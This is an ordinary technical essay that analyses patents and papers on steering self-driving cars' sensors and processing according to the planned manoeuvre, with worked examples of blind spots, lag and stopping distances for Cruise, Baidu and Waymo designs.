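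On the Cruise AV, the fixed lidars and cameras would probably have detected a car 75 metres away on the left. General Motors also described software that marked blocked areas as unknown and adjusted the driving to allow for them, and the car had a separate emergency-braking system as a backup. The two-radar example would be much more dangerous on a vehicle without that equipment, because the radars would cover only 24 of the 360 degrees around it, about 7%.

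### Changing the scan to suit the manoeuvre

A group of Cruise patents by Pranay Agrawal, the first filed in September 2019, extends the idea from where a sensor points to how densely it scans and how its data is processed. The aim is to save time. High-resolution sensors help a car identify objects accurately, but their data takes longer to process, and a car at 30 metres a second covers three metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

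Agrawal (2021), in *Intent-Based Dynamic Change of Compute Resources of Vehicle Perception System*, places a program called a perception filter between the sensors and perception. The filter receives the full sensor data, a detailed map, the car's current position and speed, and its "intent", meaning the next manoeuvre on the planned route. From the intent and the car's own state it chooses a region of interest. It then sends out up to three commands:

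- Perception receives a full-resolution crop of the region and reduced-resolution data from elsewhere.
- The main computer gives priority to data from the sensors that face the region.
- The lidars and radars scan the region densely and everything else sparsely.

The first two commands are selective processing, and the third is steered sensing. Only the first two apply to cameras, because Agrawal's cameras have a fixed mounting and field of view. They still record the whole scene in full detail, whatever part of it perception receives.

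GM Cruise Holdings' *Intent-based dynamic change of region of interest of vehicle perception system*, a later patent in the group, sets out four examples.

| Situation | Dense lidar and radar scan | High-resolution data for perception | Computing priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, high speed, staying in lane | Narrow view ahead | Road ahead | Front sensors |
| Highway, moving from the left lane to the right | Region of interest behind the car | Behind the car | Rear sensors |
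| Waiting to turn right at a junction | Left and right | Front and left | Left and front sensors |
| Residential street, low speed, straight on | None: even scan everywhere | None: low resolution everywhere | Equal for all sensors |

In the first three situations, lidar and radar scan sparsely everywhere outside the region of interest, and perception uses reduced data from the other sensors for short-range detection. Agrawal gives no figure for how sparse the scan is or how far "short range" extends.

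In the right turn, lidar and radar scan densely on both the left and the right, but only the front and left get high-resolution processing and computing priority. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb on the right, the car takes detailed measurements but analyses them at lower resolution. A second program could still check those measurements.

The lane change is more worrying because the table assigns all the dense scanning to the area behind the car while it is moving forwards at highway speed. Scanning there makes sense, since a fast car may be approaching in the right-hand lane, but a five-second lane change at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres. The car would still have tracks for vehicles it had detected ahead before the manoeuvre, but a ladder lying in the road that first came within range during the lane change would get only the sparse scan and the reduced images. An engineer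 could fix this by keeping a second region of interest ahead, just as the right turn has two.

### A hazard from the side on the highway

In the first example, a car stays in its lane on a highway and scans densely only in a narrow view ahead. Whether it detects something approaching from the side depends on how fast that object is moving. Suppose the car travels at a steady speed v and an object approaches its path at right angles at a steady speed u. If they are going to collide, the object stays at the same angle θ from straight ahead until the moment of impact, where:

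tan θ = u / v

When a car travelling at 30 metres a second is on a collision course with a pedestrian walking into the road at 1.5 metres a second, the pedestrian is 3 degrees from straight ahead. A deer running at 10 metres a second would be at 18 degrees, and a vehicle coming out of a side road at 15 metres a second would be at 27 degrees. These angles stay the same until the collision unless something changes speed or direction. Agrawal does not give the width of the dense region, but if it extends 10 degrees to each side, it contains the pedestrian but not the deer or the vehicle.

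The car needs to find the deer at least 90 metres before the crossing point, because that is its stopping distance when it brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. At that distance, the car is three seconds from the crossing point, so the deer is 30 metres to the side of the road and 95 metres from the car. If the sparse lidar scan places its shots two degrees apart, they are 3.3 metres apart at the deer. A deer with a target area of about 1.5 square metres would be hit about once in seven scans. At ten scans a second, the car travels 21 metres between hits on average, and one hit may not be enough to recognise an animal.

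The camera might do better, since it records the deer at full resolution. With 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a deer one metre tall is about 20 pixels high at 95 metres. But if the filter reduces the image to a quarter of its resolution in each direction, the deer is only five pixels high in the image that perception receives.

Even if perception detected the deer, the region of interest would not automatically move towards it, unlike in track-driven sensing. The lidar would take extra measurements of the deer only if the planner changed its intent and the region for the new intent happened to include the deer.

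The same formula also supports part of the design. A child running into the road at 3 metres a second is 6 degrees from straight ahead for a car at 30 metres a second, but 21 degrees for a car at 8. At higher speeds, more of the slow-moving dangers lie in front of the car, so a narrow scan is more reasonable on a highway, where few objects should be crossing anyway. On the residential street, where a child could come from either side, Agrawal's table gives no direction priority. The lower resolution there is also easier to accept, because a car at 8 metres a second can stop in less than 10 metres under the same assumptions. The four examples leave out the case in between, a busy city street at 13 metres a second, where the car's speed is a reason to look ahead but pedestrians are a reason to look all round.

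### The end of the programme

The highway example never applied to Cruise's early taxi service. In 2022, California allowed the company to run its taxis only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and below 30 miles an hour, or about 13 metres a second (Fortune, 2022). Left turns were common on the streets the taxis used, and they are the manoeuvre for which the turning radars are best documented.

The Origin took longer than Cruise had planned. In July 2022, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) reported that the first version had more than 40 sensors and would go into production in 2023, and that its successor would have a simpler set. Guzman (2023) reported in March 2023 that Cruise intended to test the vehicle on public roads in Texas.

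That October, another vehicle struck a woman in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. Fortune (2024) reports that regulators alleged Cruise had withheld important details from them. Cruise paused all its driverless operations and recalled part of its software because the car might try to pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* describes another recall earlier that year, after a minor crash with a city bus. The October recall addressed the car's behaviour after a collision, not where its sensors pointed.

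Cruise resumed testing in Dallas, Houston and Phoenix in 2024, but in July Mathews (2024) reported in *GM-owned Cruise has lost interest in cars without steering wheels* that the company had turned away from the Origin. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. According to *Cruise Autonomous Vehicle Division*, another unofficial compilation, GM absorbed what remained of Cruise in February 2025 and cut about half the staff.

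## Baidu: computing from the plan which sensor data to process

Baidu, the Chinese technology company behind the Apollo driving platform, patented a system in which the planner sends perception a list of the areas whose data to process next. This selective processing never turns a sensor or changes a scan. The patent, *Planning driven perception system for autonomous driving vehicles* (Zhu and Kong, 2020), is meant to reduce the heavy computation needed to process all the data from a self-driving car's several overlapping sensors. Baidu applied for it in July 2018, more than a year before the first of Cruise's intent-based patents.

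### From trajectory to regions of interest

In each 100-millisecond cycle, the planner computes a trajectory for about the next five seconds and derives a driving intent from it. There are seven intents: following the lane, changing lane, being at an intersection, nudging left, nudging right (shifting sideways without leaving the lane), merging and reversing. The planner then chooses regions of interest from eight around the car: front, back, left, right and the four diagonals between them. It sends the intent and the regions to perception, which uses them in the next cycle to select sensors and process their data.

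Each region has a range of angles and a distance. To set the angles, the software places a block about as long as the car on the relevant side and adds a 15-degree margin beyond the block's outer edges, so neighbouring regions overlap. Thirty metres ahead of the car, the margin widens the front region by about 8 metres on each side. The distance depends on the intent. The last column of the table assumes a car travelling at 50 km/h in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with a speed limit of 50 km/h on every street.

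| Region | Intent | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Following or changing lane | max(150% of speed limit, current speed) × 8 s | 167 m |
| Back | Typically reversing | (150% of speed limit − current speed) × 8 s | 56 m |
| Left or right | At an intersection | 150% of the cross street's speed limit × 8 s | 167 m |
| Left or right | Changing lane to that side | Distance to lane boundary + width of next lane + about 1 m | 6.25 m |
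| Left or right | Nudging to that side | Distance to lane boundary + about 1 m | 2.75 m |
| Diagonal | Any | The larger distance of the two neighbouring regions | 56 m for back-left in a left lane change |

The front region extends 167 metres, the distance covered in eight seconds at 150% of the limit, which is 75 km/h or 20.8 metres a second. The back region extends 56 metres, the distance covered in eight seconds at 6.9 metres a second, the difference between 75 and 50 km/h.

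The rear formula gives the distance from which a vehicle travelling at 1.5 times the speed limit would catch up with the car in eight seconds. If the car slowed to 10 km/h, the region would grow to 144 metres, as it should, because traffic would then catch up faster. Zhu and Kong describe the back region as typically used for reversing, which is odd because the formula suits a car driving forwards. But the rear distance still matters in a lane change, because the back-left region uses it too.

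The front formula is less cautious because it leaves out the speed of oncoming traffic. A car at 50 km/h and an oncoming vehicle at 75 km/h approach each other at 125 km/h, so they close the 167 metres in 4.8 seconds, slightly less time than the plan covers.

### A motorcycle behind the car

Zhu and Kong list the favoured regions for two of the seven intents. (The patent's text has "front-right" twice for the lane change, but the reference number beside the first one belongs to the front-left region.)

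| Intent | Favoured regions | Omitted regions |
|---|---|---|
| Following the lane | Front-left, front, front-right | Left, right, back-left, back, back-right |
| Changing to the left lane | Front-left, front, front-right, left, back-left | Right, back, back-right |

A car that is following its lane therefore favours three regions out of eight. Imagine it at 50 km/h, with a motorcycle coming up in the left lane at 90 km/h. The motorcycle is 30 metres behind, in the back-left region, and gains 1.1 metres in each cycle. If perception ignores the omitted regions completely, and a slow van ahead then makes the planner want the left lane, events run like this:

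| Time | Regions perception processes | Motorcycle in the internal map | Planner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Front three | Absent | Keep lane; process the front three regions |
| 0.1 s | Front three | Absent | Change left; also process left and back-left |
| 0.2 s | All five | New track, with a position but no speed | Change left, unless the position alone is reason to stop |
| 0.3 s | All five | Track with a rough speed | Keep lane; process the front three regions |
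| 0.4 s | Front three | Old track without new measurements | Keep lane |

The rear sensors record the motorcycle throughout, but perception does not process their data until 0.2 seconds. Until then, the system has no track or forecast for the motorcycle, and the planner calculates as though the left lane were empty. Once perception processes the data, a radar would supply the motorcycle's speed at once, but a lidar or camera needs a second position to estimate it, and a 20-centimetre error between the two positions changes the estimate by 2 metres a second.

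At 0.1 seconds, the planner made its first lane-change plan using data that perception had selected for following the lane. Any change of plan has this one-cycle lag. The lag does little harm in an ordinary lane change, because a car that takes five seconds to change lanes moves sideways less than a centimetre in the first 0.2 seconds.

Emergencies are different because the planner may have to choose between braking and swerving left, for example when a child runs out from behind a parked van. Suppose it swerves because the left lane seems empty, and one cycle later perception detects a motorcycle beside the car. By then the car has travelled 1.4 metres without braking. If braking at 6 metres per second squared one cycle earlier would have stopped the car just short of the child, braking at the same rate now means it hits the child at √(2 × 6 × 1.4), or about 4 metres a second (15 km/h).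 If the planner needs a second cycle to establish the motorcycle's speed, the impact is at about 21 km/h.

Because the intent comes from the trajectory, perception starts processing the back-left region only after the planner has planned a lane change. Zhu and Kong do not specify whether the internal map marks an unprocessed region as free or unknown. If it is marked as free, the planner plans the lane change before perception has checked the lane. If it is marked as unknown and the planner is not allowed to enter unknown space, the planner never plans the change, so the region is never processed. A planner could avoid this by planning a lane change that begins one second later. The trajectory would already contain the change, and perception would have about ten cycles to examine the lane before the car started to move into it.

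The last row of the table points to another weakness. When the planner abandons the lane change, its intent returns to lane following, and perception stops processing the region that contains the motorcycle. The motorcycle passes a little over two seconds later. Trackers usually delete a track after a period without new detections, and if this one did so before the motorcycle passed, the left lane would seem empty again and the planner could restart the lane change. The obvious remedy is a track-driven rule that keeps processing any region with a moving object in it.

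### Checking again before the plan takes effect

A newer method removes most of the lag by repeating the selection within a single camera frame. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to a driver who checks the blind spot before changing lanes because a car there would change the decision, even if one is unlikely.

Their software first runs a cheap, low-resolution detector over the whole image, and the planner chooses an action from the result. The software then adds imaginary objects to the scene, one at a time, and checks whether each would change the action. If S is the detected scene, π(S) the planner's action and x the position and motion of an imaginary object, the places to examine are:

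Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {x}) ≠ π(S) }

A high-resolution detector processes the parts of the image where those objects would appear. It also rechecks the detections that led to the current action, in case the car is braking for something that isn't there. If the new detections change the action, the software works out which places to examine next and repeats the process until none are left. In 1992, Ulysses-2 similarly skipped searches that could not change the car's next action.

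On three driving datasets, the planner, a braking controller, chose the same action in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames with this method as with a high-resolution detector running on the whole image. The method processed 22% to 27% as many pixels. At ten frames a second, a 2% disagreement rate means the actions differ in one frame every five seconds on average, although a wrong command lasting one frame may have little effect.

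Unlike Baidu's fixed lists, this method examines every part of the image at least at low resolution and uses the current plan to choose which parts to examine more closely. But the imaginary objects all approach at one fixed speed, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss places that matter. A motorcycle moving much faster than the imaginary objects could be dangerous at a distance where none of them would have changed the plan.

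### "Ignored" or "focus more"

The motorcycle example assumes the strictest reading of Baidu's patent. The abstract supports that reading, stating that data from unrelated sensors "may be ignored". The detailed description is milder, stating that perception will "focus more" on the sensors covering the three front regions when the car follows its lane, and "pay more attention" to those covering the five regions in a lane change. Under that wording, perception might still process the rear data at a lower resolution or less often, and could detect the motorcycle before the planner chose to move into the left lane. The patent's claims, which define what it legally protects, require perception to process data selectively from certain sensors but set no minimum for how much data it must process from the rest.

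The effect also depends on the car's equipment, because the patent's method selects whole sensors. A spinning lidar on the roof covers all eight regions. Ignoring unrelated sensors would exclude data from the rear cameras and radars, but the motorcycle would still appear in the lidar data unless the software also discarded that part of the point cloud.

Another Baidu patent, filed three months earlier, does require processing everywhere. In *Perception and planning collaboration framework for autonomous driving* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the planner looks up the driving situation in a table and sends perception the corners of a "critical region". Perception processes three-dimensional data at higher resolution inside that region and two-dimensional data at lower resolution everywhere else, which takes less time. For driving straight ahead, the critical region includes the parts of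 the neighbouring lanes right beside the car, which Zhu and Kong's list omits. Perception would process a cyclist riding alongside at the higher resolution under this scheme, but possibly not at all under the strict reading of Zhu and Kong's patent. It would probably process the motorcycle 30 metres back at the lower resolution, and might or might not detect it.

### Whether Baidu used it

Like Cruise's patents, these two contain no test results and do not show that the company built the invention. The European Patent Office's *Planning Driven Perception System for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2021) lists granted patents on Zhu and Kong's invention in Europe, Japan, China and the United States, so Baidu evidently thought the idea was worth protecting.

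Baidu's open-source software, Apollo, filters lidar data by region of interest, but according to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the region comes from the road map. The filter keeps points on roads and junctions and removes buildings and trees, whatever the car is about to do. If the mapped area ends at the kerb, the filter also removes the points from a pedestrian waiting on the pavement. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* lists the planner's outputs as a trajectory, an emergency-stop signal, its decisions and debugging data, with no regions for perception to process. That document describes an early release, and Baidu's own robotaxis may run different code.

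Baidu did use the plan to allocate computation at a later stage. In *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) describe prediction software that Baidu installed on several test fleets in China and the United States. The software ranks each detected obstacle as "caution" or "normal", partly from the car's previous planned trajectories. For a "caution" vehicle, it runs a neural network that uses a detailed picture of the surroundings to forecast the vehicle's whole path. For a "normal" one, it runs a simpler model that predicts which lane or junction exit the vehicle will take. It uses a separate model for pedestrians, whatever their rank. A wrong ranking could produce a poor forecast, but it could not make the car overlook the motorcycle, because the software ranks only obstacles that perception has already detected.

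### Changing the resolution of the whole image

Processing less data does not always lead to worse driving. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham and Ho, 2026) compares the braking decisions that followed when the same detector ran on low-resolution and high-resolution camera images. In one test on 3,376 frames, the higher resolution changed the quality of the decision in 273, or 8%. Across all the main tests, it made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of the cases where it made any difference. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the software misjudged the bus's position, and the car braked hard even though the bus was not in its path.

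Extra processing also delays the car's reaction. If v is the car's speed, a its braking deceleration and L the delay between measurement and action, the stopping distance is:

d = v² / 2a + vL

At 50 km/h, a car travels another 0.7 metres during every 50 milliseconds of delay. Weng and Yun at the University of Kansas built an end-to-end driving network that can reduce image detail to run faster while the car is moving (*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, 2026). It uses a single camera and processes images either at full resolution or at three quarters of the width and height, which leaves 56% of the pixels.

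A network trained at one image resolution tends to work badly at another, partly because of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread. Those statistics change with the size of the image. Weng and Yun used the same main weights for both resolutions but separate normalisation values for each, which take up little memory. They started from an existing network and retrained its image-processing layers on 50,000 frames, using a frozen copy of the original as a teacher so that the retrained network would drive much the same way.

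Weng and Yun tested the switching network in two simulated towns in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network switched to full resolution within 5 metres of a traffic light and switched back once the car was more than 15 metres away. They added fixed delays to the commands to represent slower and faster computers. The table below compares the switching network with networks fixed at one resolution, and each row covers 12 runs.

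| Resolution | Delay | Runs with a collision | Routes completed | Red-light violations, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarter | 50 ms | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Full | 100 ms | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Three-quarter | 100 ms | 3 | 12 | 43 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 | 12 | 17 |
| Full | 150 ms | 7 | 11 | 18 |

Switching gave almost the same number of red-light violations as full resolution, and about a third as many as the lower resolution. The evidence on collisions is weaker. With 12 runs each, the difference between no collisions and two could easily be chance, but the difference between none and seven probably isn't. Driving got much worse once the delay reached about 150 milliseconds, and at 200 almost no run finished its route at either resolution. On a slow computer, processing everything in full detail can be the more dangerous choice, which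 is the best argument for a scheme like Baidu's.

The two schemes save computation in different ways. Baidu's planner chooses a region, and an object outside it may get no processing. The Kansas network always processes the whole image, so a pedestrian 20 pixels tall shrinks to 15 pixels anywhere in the image. Only the distance to a traffic light controls the switch, not the plan or any track. The simulation supplied that distance, and Weng and Yun suggest that a real car could get it from a map.

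Five metres is a short distance for such a switch, because a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 100 milliseconds can stop within it only from about 26 km/h or less. At higher speeds, the network has to recognise a red light in the lower-resolution image for the car to stop in time. A temporary light at roadworks might not be on the map, and the image would then stay at the lower resolution, which produced 42 violations in 12 runs, until the car had passed the light.

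## Waymo: a steerable long-range lidar and a price on looking

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has patents that go further than Baidu's because they cover changing what a sensor measures, not only which data the car processes. In 2017 Waymo announced new sensors for its Chrysler Pacifica minivans, including a long-range lidar "capable of quickly zooming into objects on the road". The company said it could detect a football helmet two football fields (roughly 200 metres) away. According to Waymo's *Fact Sheet* on lidar, the device worked with the main lidar to zoom in any direction around the car, and at the same distance could pick out a cyclist waving the minivan past.

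The minivan's cameras and radars each covered the full circle, so it did not rely on the zooming lidar alone in any direction. Short-range lidars also covered the area right around the body. Neither document explains what controlled where the long-range lidar zoomed. Waymo's patents describe several possibilities but don't establish which one the minivan used.

### Turning an eight-degree view

*Long range steerable LIDAR system* (Droz, Pennecot and colleagues, 2018) describes a car with two lidars in a roof dome and others on its sides. Its example figures date from 2015, when the company applied for the patent. The last column of the table applies them to a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall.

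| Lidar | Field of view (width × height) | Scans per second | Range | Points on a pedestrian at that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, on the roof | 360° × 20° | 10 | 100 m | about 5 |
| Steerable, on the roof | 8° × 15° | 4 | 300 m | about 10 |
| On each side of the car | 270° × 110° | 4 | 30 m | about 13 |

The steerable lidar has a single laser beam. A mirror on a spring swings the beam up and down 140 times a second, which makes 280 vertical lines a second, or 70 in each scan. When a scan covers eight degrees, its lines are about 0.1 degrees apart. At 200 metres, such a lidar would put about two points on a football helmet in each scan, enough to register an object but not to recognise a helmet.

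A motor turns the whole unit to aim it in a new direction. Covering the full circle would take about 11 seconds, with 45 positions at a quarter of a second each. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) covers 280 metres, almost the lidar's entire range. A regular sweep would be too slow for traffic, so something has to choose where the lidar points.

In the patent, the lidar turns when its controller receives "target information", which can be a type of object, a position or a range of angles. Droz and colleagues give three examples. If another sensor detects a possible pedestrian near a crosswalk, the lidar turns towards that spot. If the wide lidar detects a car passing on the right, the steerable one examines that car in more detail. When the vehicle approaches an intersection, the steerable lidar checks left and right for traffic.

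The lidar points at the pedestrian and the passing car because a sensor has already detected them. It can check the intersection even if no sensor has detected traffic there. This check is close to planner-driven sensing, although Droz and colleagues do not say whether the car's intended turn affects where the lidar points.

This affects how far ahead the steerable lidar is useful. If the wide lidar has to detect an object first, the steerable one can only add detail within 100 metres. To use its remaining 200 metres of range, the car needs a direction from a longer-range sensor or from a rule such as the one for intersections. The patent's legal claims require the target information to come from an initial three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, which suits the passing car better than the intersection. In a follow-up application with the same title, Droz, Pennecot and colleagues (2018)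 widened the wording to "target or directional information", but the first claim still starts from such a picture.

### Denser scanning where something has changed

A lidar can also concentrate on part of the scene while still scanning the rest. *Wide-view LIDAR with areas of special attention* (Templeton, Droz and Zhu, 2018) describes a lidar that first scans its whole zone at an even resolution. Software then selects regions for the next scan to cover more densely. It can choose the edges of objects, moving objects and their forecast positions, distant objects, objects with too few points to identify, or anything absent from an earlier "baseline" scan of the same place.

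The angle between one shot and the next is:

Δθ = ω / f

Here ω is the beam's turning speed and f is the number of pulses per second. A lidar that turns ten times a second covers 3,600 degrees a second, so a laser firing 18,000 pulses a second spaces them 0.2 degrees apart. Doubling the pulse rate or halving the turning speed would reduce the gap to 0.1 degrees.

Firing faster doesn't affect the rest of the scan, but it heats the laser. Templeton and colleagues include a process for firing faster than the laser can sustain without overheating, which it can do only temporarily. Slowing the beam avoids the extra heat but leaves less time for the rest of the scan. If the beam crosses a 30-degree region at half speed and the lidar still has to finish its turn in a tenth of a second, the beam must cross the other 330 degrees 10% faster. This widens the gaps there from 0.2 to 0.22 degrees, a far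 smaller loss than turning an eight-degree lidar away from everything else.

Scanning the forecast position of a moving object is track-driven, but a steered system doesn't have to favour objects the car already knows about. When it compares a scan with a baseline, it sends extra shots to things the car had no reason to expect. If a ladder has fallen onto a road that was clear in the baseline scan, the difference makes the ladder a region of interest.

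But the first, evenly spaced scan still has to hit the ladder. Templeton and colleagues mention that some lidars use a lens to spread each pulse until it fills the gap to the next one. Each measurement becomes less precise, but small objects no longer fall between pulses. The spread pulse also puts less light on a small object, so the echo may be too weak to detect. When a pulse produces no echo, the software can record the lidar's maximum range as the distance, as if the way were clear up to that point.

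### Points of interest and sectors

*Sensor steering for multi-directional long-range perception* (Kunz, 2023), a patent Waymo applied for in December 2019, describes how to share one lidar among several directions. According to its abstract, the system finds points of interest around the vehicle and gives each a priority score. It divides at least part of the surroundings into sectors, each with at least one point of interest, and adjusts the lidar to scan each sector.

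Suppose a car is waiting at the end of a side road to turn left onto a main road. Traffic keeps to the right, so the car has to cross the vehicles coming from the left and join those coming from the right. It has identified three points of interest. Its lidar has an eight-degree field of view and makes four scans a second, as in the earlier patent. The scores in this example are invented.

| Point of interest | Direction | Priority score | Sector |
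|---|---|---|---|
| Van approaching | 86° to the left | 9 | Left |
| Cyclist in front of the van | 82° to the left | 6 | Left |
| Pedestrian on the far pavement | Straight ahead | 4 | Ahead |

The van and the cyclist are four degrees apart, so one view covers both. If the lidar alternates between the sectors, it measures each about every half second, plus the time it takes to turn. The abstract does not specify how the scores affect the scanning, so the lidar might instead use them to scan the left sector first or more often.

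The car has found no point of interest on the right, so it has no sector there. A motorcycle approaches from that side at 25 metres a second. The steerable lidar could have detected it 300 metres away, 12 seconds before it reached the junction. The wide lidar detects it at 100 metres, only four seconds before. If the turn takes five seconds and the car has just started, the motorcycle arrives while the car is still in the way. On a city street with traffic at 15 metres a second, the wide lidar would give 6.7 seconds' warning, enough to finish the turn. A full circle of radar, like the minivan's, might detect the motorcycle earlier in both cases.

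The outcome depends on what counts as a point of interest, which the abstract doesn't specify. If the term covers only objects the car has detected, another sensor must detect the motorcycle before the lidar turns towards it. If it also covers places, the software could put a point on the empty road to the right because the car is about to turn onto it. The lidar could then find the motorcycle at 300 metres, and the scheme would be partly planner-driven, like Cruise's ranked regions.

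The abstract gives no rule for directions outside the sectors, but the full patent may include one. The sectors could also be wide enough to include the empty directions. Two 180-degree sectors would cover the whole circle, but a lidar with an eight-degree view would need more than five seconds to scan each one. A simpler safeguard would be a priority that rises the longer a direction goes unmeasured, which Cruise's ranking lacked.

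### Putting a price on a better view

A car can also improve its view by moving. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014) proposes weighing the value of new information against the risk of obtaining it. The patent, which Google applied for in 2012, covers changing lanes or speed, as well as turning a sensor, zooming a camera and processing data differently.

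In the main example, a car has stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly. If it moved into the left-hand lane and pulled up beside the truck, the chance would be 90%. The car's software gives full knowledge of the light a value of 100, so the expected gain from moving there is 30.

For the risk, the software multiplies the severity of each possible bad event by its probability and adds up the results. If V is the value of a piece of information, Δp the increase in the chance of obtaining it, m the severity of a bad event and q its probability, the score is:

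score = Σ V Δp − Σ m q

Teller and Lombrozo give these figures for the lane change:

| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
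| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

Without a planned right turn, the risk cost is 8 and the score is 22. This is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. A planned right turn adds 50 to the risk cost, more than all the other risks combined. The cost is then 58 and the score is −28, so the car stays behind the truck.

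The scheme gives little weight to the cost of not looking elsewhere. Lost information accounts for 1.5 of the 8 points. Teller and Lombrozo define this cost as the expected harm to the car's control processes, which could in principle include failing to detect a pedestrian. But they assign a severity of 10 to losing the camera's information, compared with 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. The lane change would stop being worthwhile if the lost view added 12 points to the cost, which would happen if it raised the chance of hitting a pedestrian by 0.012 percentage points, or about one in 8,300. It is hard to believe anyone could reliably estimate such a small probability for one street corner at one moment.

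The estimate would matter even more for a steerable lidar. The main downside of changing lanes is a possible collision during or after the move, but when a car stays where it is and turns a sensor, almost the only downside is the information it gives up. If the software undervalues that information, nearly every turn of the sensor will seem worthwhile.

The gain has a similar weakness, because the software counts only the improvements that someone has told it to value. Besides the traffic light, Teller and Lombrozo note that the left-hand lane might give the camera a better view of a street corner, which would help the programs that search for pedestrians. The score can therefore include the benefit of checking a place where the car has not detected anyone, but only if a designer has given that place a value.

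The risk penalty for a new position can also include either all of its risks or only the increase over the current position. Counting them all treats staying put as risk-free, although a pedestrian could run in front of the car in either lane. Elsewhere, the patent gives the chance of hitting a pedestrian as 0.1% in the lane nearest the kerb and 0.07% in the lane nearest the middle of the road. With a severity of 100,000, the penalties would be 100 and 70 points. Counting the full 70 would rule out the lane change, while counting the difference would add 30 points in its favour. One passage reverses the subtraction, which would penalise a car for moving to the safer lane.

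In another example, the car estimates how long a light will stay red, uses the camera to examine something else, and turns it back just before it expects green. A wrong estimate does little harm, since the car is stopped and would merely start late. Doing the same at a green light would be dangerous, because a moving car could miss the change to red.

In a continuation of the patent with the same title, Teller and Lombrozo (2015) let the car adjust an action that is too risky instead of rejecting it. For instance, the car could turn a sensor less far, then recalculate the gain and the risk. It repeats this until the risk is acceptable for the expected gain or no further adjustment is worth making. A smaller turn may keep part of the old view, but the calculation still relies on the same estimate of the lost part's value.

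### Surround coverage since 2020

The steerable lidar is absent from Waymo's later descriptions of its sensors. Waymo (2020) described a fifth-generation system with a 360-degree lidar, which had a range of more than 300 metres, and four short-range lidars around the sides. The company said that a decade of testing had shown the benefit of radars with "a persistent view of their entire surroundings". Its new radars covered the whole scene at once, and their fields of view overlapped with one another and with those of the cameras and lidars. Cruise had instead used radars that turned.

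The fifth-generation cars also had cameras placed to look past a truck in front. Extra cameras can sometimes give a car a view it would otherwise have to change lanes to get, though these would not solve every case in Teller and Lombrozo's example.

Waymo said in February 2026 that its sixth-generation vision system "can see everywhere at once". Neither this description nor the one from 2020 mentions a lidar that turns or zooms. The 2026 announcement does mention a change in how the lidar "illuminates a scene", which Waymo links to bad weather, road spray and highly reflective signs. It also mentions software that can "dynamically optimize the performance of every sensing component". This could mean that software alters the scan while the car is driving, but it could equally refer to how the car processes the data.

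Waymo may still use some form of steering, and it has continued to patent it. Templeton, Droz and Zhu (2024) received another patent on areas of special attention, from an application filed in 2022. A further application on Kunz's method, *Sensor Steering for Multi-Directional Long-Range Perception* (2023), appeared three months after his patent. But, as with Cruise and Baidu, patents are weak evidence about the cars on the road. Waymo's public descriptions are also consistent with a 360-degree lidar that fires more densely in some directions as it turns.

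The surround lidar's longer range removes one of the main reasons for steering a lidar. In the 2015 design, the wide lidar reached 100 metres and only the steerable one reached 300. If a lidar can detect a motorcycle at 300 metres in every direction, the car waiting to turn left gets its 12 seconds of warning without choosing the right-hand road as a point of interest.

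## Light curtains: measuring where the system is uncertain, or where it must be sure

A lidar can find an object at any distance within its range, but a light curtain detects objects only on one thin surface at a time. Software chooses where to put that surface. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the device and tried two rules for placing the curtains. In 2020 they placed curtains where an object detector was most uncertain. In 2021 they added randomly placed curtains, which let them calculate the chance of finding an object that nothing in the system had predicted. Neither rule is planner-driven, since the first relies on perception software and the second on random placement.

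### A sheet of laser light and a camera

Wang, Bartels and colleagues described the first version in *Programmable Triangulation Light Curtains* in 2018. A lens spreads a laser beam into a flat, upright sheet of light, and a camera next to the laser records one column of pixels at a time. The sheet crosses the column's field of view along a vertical line in the street. The laser lights any object on that line, and the column records a bright spot. Otherwise, the column stays dark. A mirror then turns the sheet for the next column, and the successive lines form the curtain. Seen from above, the curtain is a path across the street that can bend towards or away from the car.

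The first device produced 5.6 curtains a second. Bartels, Wang and colleagues raised this to 60 in *Agile Depth Sensing Using Triangulation Light Curtains* by using a camera whose shutter already exposes one line of pixels after another. A cyclist riding at 15 metres a second moves 2.7 metres between curtains with the first device and 25 centimetres with the second, so the cyclist is much less likely to pass undetected between two scans.

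A curtain also has some thickness, because each pixel covers a small angle. If z is the distance, δ the pixel's angle in radians and b the gap between laser and camera, the thickness is roughly:

U ≈ z²δ / b

With a pixel angle of 0.08 degrees and a gap of 20 centimetres, the curtain is 0.7 metres thick at 10 metres and 2.8 metres thick at 20 metres. A thicker curtain is more likely to touch an object but locates it less exactly.

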